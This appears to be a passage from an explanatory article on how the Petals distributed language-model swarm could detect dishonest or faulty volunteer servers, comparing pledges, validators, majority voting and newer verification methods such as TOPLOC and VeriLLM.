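Faulty servers can also return wrong gradients during fine-tuning. Suppose a parameter is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.1. The client should lower the parameter to 0.30. If a server reverses the gradient's sign, the client raises the parameter to 0.70 and makes the model worse.

A user would probably notice if the error kept rising, but could easily miss a small bias. The damage outlasts the session because it stays in the saved parameters. It affects other users only if they download those parameters. Borzunov and colleagues encourage users to share such parameters through the Hugging Face Hub, an online library of models.

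Testing the trained parameters on the chain of servers used for training may not reveal a faulty server. If a server skips a block throughout training, the parameters adapt to the faulty model and may score well on that chain but badly elsewhere. Testing them on different servers or a trusted machine is safer.

Some servers will be faulty by accident. The Petals FAQ asks contributors to keep modified servers off the public swarm and test them on a private one, for example with a 560-million-parameter BLOOM model split between two servers. Nothing in the FAQ suggests that the public swarm would detect a contributor who ignored this request.

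### The chance of meeting a faulty server

Longer chains are more likely to include a faulty server. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of servers in the swarm are faulty and each server in a chain is drawn independently. A chain of *n* servers then has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of including at least one faulty server. That is 14% for three servers and 68% for 22, both possible chain lengths for BLOOM.

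The calculation fails if one person runs many of the servers. In a swarm of 100 servers, one operator might run all five faulty ones and pin them to the same blocks. If nobody else holds those blocks, every chain includes a faulty server. If five honest servers also hold them and clients choose evenly among the ten, half of all chains include a faulty server. Accidental faults can also cluster, for example if a software update breaks every server with a certain type of GPU.

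### Pledges and published hashes

In their 2022 paper, Borzunov and colleagues proposed deterring cheating by having each server deposit some points as a pledge, perhaps in return for charging more. For each request, the server would publish a cryptographic hash (a checksum that is very hard to forge) of its inputs and outputs. Anyone who had the inputs could repeat the calculation and claim the pledge if they found a mismatch and a trusted third party confirmed it. The checker might be a suspicious client or a "bounty hunter" who sends requests to many servers to look for errors.

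Cheating still pays if

*g* > *p* × *L*,

where *g* is the gain from cheating on one request, *p* is the chance that someone proves it, and *L* is the pledge. If a host gains one point per request and risks 1,000, cheating pays whenever the chance of proof is below one in 1,000. The pledge also does little to stop someone who cares more about changing a particular answer than about points.

Bounty hunters pay for every check but earn money only when they find a cheat. If cheating is rare, they lose money and stop looking, which makes cheating safer. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar problem called the verifier's dilemma, in which people who check mostly honest work are tempted to approve it without looking.

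Hashes would also flag honest servers, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round to a different result. Suppose two servers each keep three digits and add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. One starts with 100, rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, and gets 100. The other adds the small numbers first, gets 100.8, and rounds up to 101, so their hashes won't match.

Such differences are common in practice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the likeliest token. Special software can remove most of this variation on identical hardware, but Petals volunteers use whatever they own. The 14 machines in the developers' real-world test had five types of GPU. According to the FAQ, hosts whose cards can't do 8-bit multiplication should turn it off, so two honest servers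 may hold the same block at different precision.

A fair check would therefore have to compare the numbers themselves and allow small differences. It would also reduce privacy somewhat, because whoever settles a dispute needs the activations and could recover the user's text from them.

### Disguised tests and bans

The 2023 paper replaces bounty hunters with validators, peers that would regularly send test requests to servers and ban any that answered incorrectly. The tests would have to look like ordinary requests, or a dishonest server could recognize them and answer only those correctly. A validator would also need the correct output for comparison, which it could get, for example, by running the same blocks on a trusted machine.

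Random cheating is fairly easy to catch with enough tests. If a server corrupts 1% of requests at random, 100 tests have a 63% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and about 300 tests have a 95% chance. But in Petals, each new token is a separate request to every server in the chain, so until the server is caught, a user who receives a 200-token answer through it has an 87% chance of at least one corrupted step.

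Targeted cheating is much harder to catch. Hosts can recover users' text, so a dishonest host could corrupt its outputs only for prompts about a certain company or from one network address. It would pass thousands of tests on other subjects from other addresses. Validators would need to send realistic, varied text from changing addresses, and they might still miss an attack on one person.

A banned host could return under a new identity for free, so it would lose little unless joining also required a pledge.

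### Comparing several chains

Borzunov and colleagues also suggest that a client could send the same data through several chains with no servers in common and compare the results. If two chains disagree, the client knows that something is wrong but not which chain to believe. With three chains, it can take a majority vote.

A user could try this comparison with the existing software by loading the model twice with `allowed_servers` lists that don't overlap. Both copies should receive the same tokens at every step, because one different token would make their later outputs diverge. The comparison should also allow for rounding differences.

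Voting helps much less when the chains are long. The table uses the same assumption that 5% of servers are faulty and independent.

| Event | Chains of 3 servers | Chains of 22 servers |
|---|---|---|
| A single chain contains a faulty server | 14% | 68% |
| Both of two chains do | 2% | 46% |
| At least two of three chains do | 6% | 75% |
| At least two of three servers are faulty at some stage | 2% | 15% |

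With three chains of 22 servers, there is a 75% chance that at most one chain is entirely honest. If faulty servers make unrelated errors, the client may get three different answers and no majority.

The last row shows the benefit of comparing results after every stage instead of only at the end. The client would send the same activations to three servers, take the result that at least two agree on, and pass it to the next three. This would also identify the server that disagreed. Servers rarely hold exactly the same blocks, but Petals lets a client ask a server to run only some of its blocks, so this should be possible where enough servers have blocks in common.

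Colluding servers can defeat all of these comparisons. If one operator runs the last server in two chains, it can return the same false activations from both. A client that compares only those two chains will see a match, and a client that adds a third will accept the false result by majority vote. The client can't tell that the same operator runs both servers, even when the chains have no machines in common.

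Each extra chain also exposes the text to more people. Three chains of 22 servers would send it to 66 servers, most of which could probably recover it, so the method is suitable only for text that is already public. In a small swarm it may not work at all, because some blocks may have only one server.

### Reward points and reputation

At present, volunteers have little reason to fake the work to save effort, since they could turn the server off. The 2023 proposal would give them a reason, because validators would visit servers and issue points to their owners. A host could then collect points with very little computing by answering the validators correctly and sending made-up numbers to everyone else.

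In the July 2023 FAQ, the developers said they were working on "bloom points", run by a central service. They did not plan to let people exchange points for money, which would limit what hosts could gain by cheating. Hosts could spend points on faster service or "increased security guarantees", which the FAQ doesn't explain. If this meant access to better-checked servers, a host could cheat other users and spend the points on reliable answers for themselves.

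Bans and points together would form a crude reputation system by tying a host's past behaviour to an identity. But points are a currency, so a low balance might only mean that the host had spent them. Neither paper suggests that clients should prefer servers with more points. A host could also behave well for months to build trust and then cheat on one valuable request.

### What the developers built

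The developers built and tested a way to replace failed servers. A later change, recorded in Petals' *Commit Graph* (a log of changes to the code), steers clients away from servers without enough memory for a request. Neither feature shows whether a server's answers are correct.

The points system probably never launched. A later Petals README, from the time of Llama 3.1 in 2024, offers a different reward: people who host ten or more blocks can have their name shown on the swarm monitor. The code stopped changing in September 2024. Pledges depended on points, so they probably never launched either, and the project's pages describe no working validators. It is less clear whether machines ever compared checksums, because the 2023 paper says only that they "can".

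### Newer ways to check a model's work

In newer methods, a checker processes the finished text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Petals developer Max Ryabinin, uses this to check a provider that runs a whole model. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the model's final activations, which rounding affects least, and packs them into a 258-byte proof. The checker runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. It rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part that sets a number's rough size, or if the finer digits differ too much.

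In tests, honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 such mismatches, while secretly changing the prompt caused at least 67. The method produced no false positives or false negatives. Producing the proof took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how a project used the method while training a model with the help of untrusted machines. Validators checked random samples of the work, and the project rewarded valid results and penalized invalid ones.

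TOPLOC would partly fit Petals. The client already receives the final activations, so it could make TOPLOC's record of them itself. The client also picks the tokens, so a server couldn't write the text with a cheaper model and use the real one only to produce the proof, as a provider can under TOPLOC. However, the checker needs the whole model, and a failed check doesn't show which server was at fault. The TOPLOC paper also lists skipping layers, an obvious way for a Petals server to cheat, as a possible attack that needs more study.

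Karvonen and colleagues' method, which compresses activations into short fingerprints, is more sensitive. From two tokens, it could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly, while TOPLOC has difficulty detecting changes this small. The checker sets the tolerance by measuring a range of acceptable machines. This would suit Petals' mix of GPUs, but a wider range makes subtle cheating harder to detect.

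VeriLLM fits Petals most closely because Wang and colleagues designed it for models split among many machines. A scheduler records the activations that pass between servers. For each group of layers, it randomly picks other servers that hold the same layers, gives them the recorded inputs and compares their outputs with the originals. No checker needs the whole model, and an error can be traced to a particular server. Checks use the same request format as ordinary work, so servers can't easily tell them apart.

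On a ten-machine network running a 7-billion-parameter model, this caught more than 99.8% of each of four kinds of cheating, including forged text and the use of lower-precision weights. The penalty followed within about three seconds. Wang and colleagues say checking adds about 1% overhead to generating the text, but their detailed timings show that it took 3.5% of the total time for a request, which is still small.

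A Petals version of VeriLLM could use the client as the record keeper, since the client already stores what it sends to each server. The rest would take more work, because VeriLLM also needs deposits that cheaters can lose, a public ledger, a scheduler and an honest majority among the possible checkers. An operator with enough servers could break that majority, and every checker could recover the text from the activations it receives. The checks would also have to allow for differences in precision between honest Petals servers.

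Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust other checkers, but they are far too slow. One system, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to prepare a proof for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a lighter approach that ties each set of activations and weights to a short code, so a checker can audit a run with a few proofs instead of repeating all of it.

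Someone with a single GPU and enough ordinary memory can already check Petals' answers by using offloading to run the finished text through a local copy of the model at similar precision. In Borzunov and colleagues' tests with Llama 2 (70B), offloading processed a 128-token text at 18 tokens per second. At that speed, checking an answer of that length would take about seven seconds, while writing one by offloading would take 15 minutes. If the Petals client always took the likeliest token, its choices should match the local copy's at nearly every position, except where two tokens were almost tied. If the client chose tokens at random, the user would need to save the probabilities the client calculated and compare those instead.
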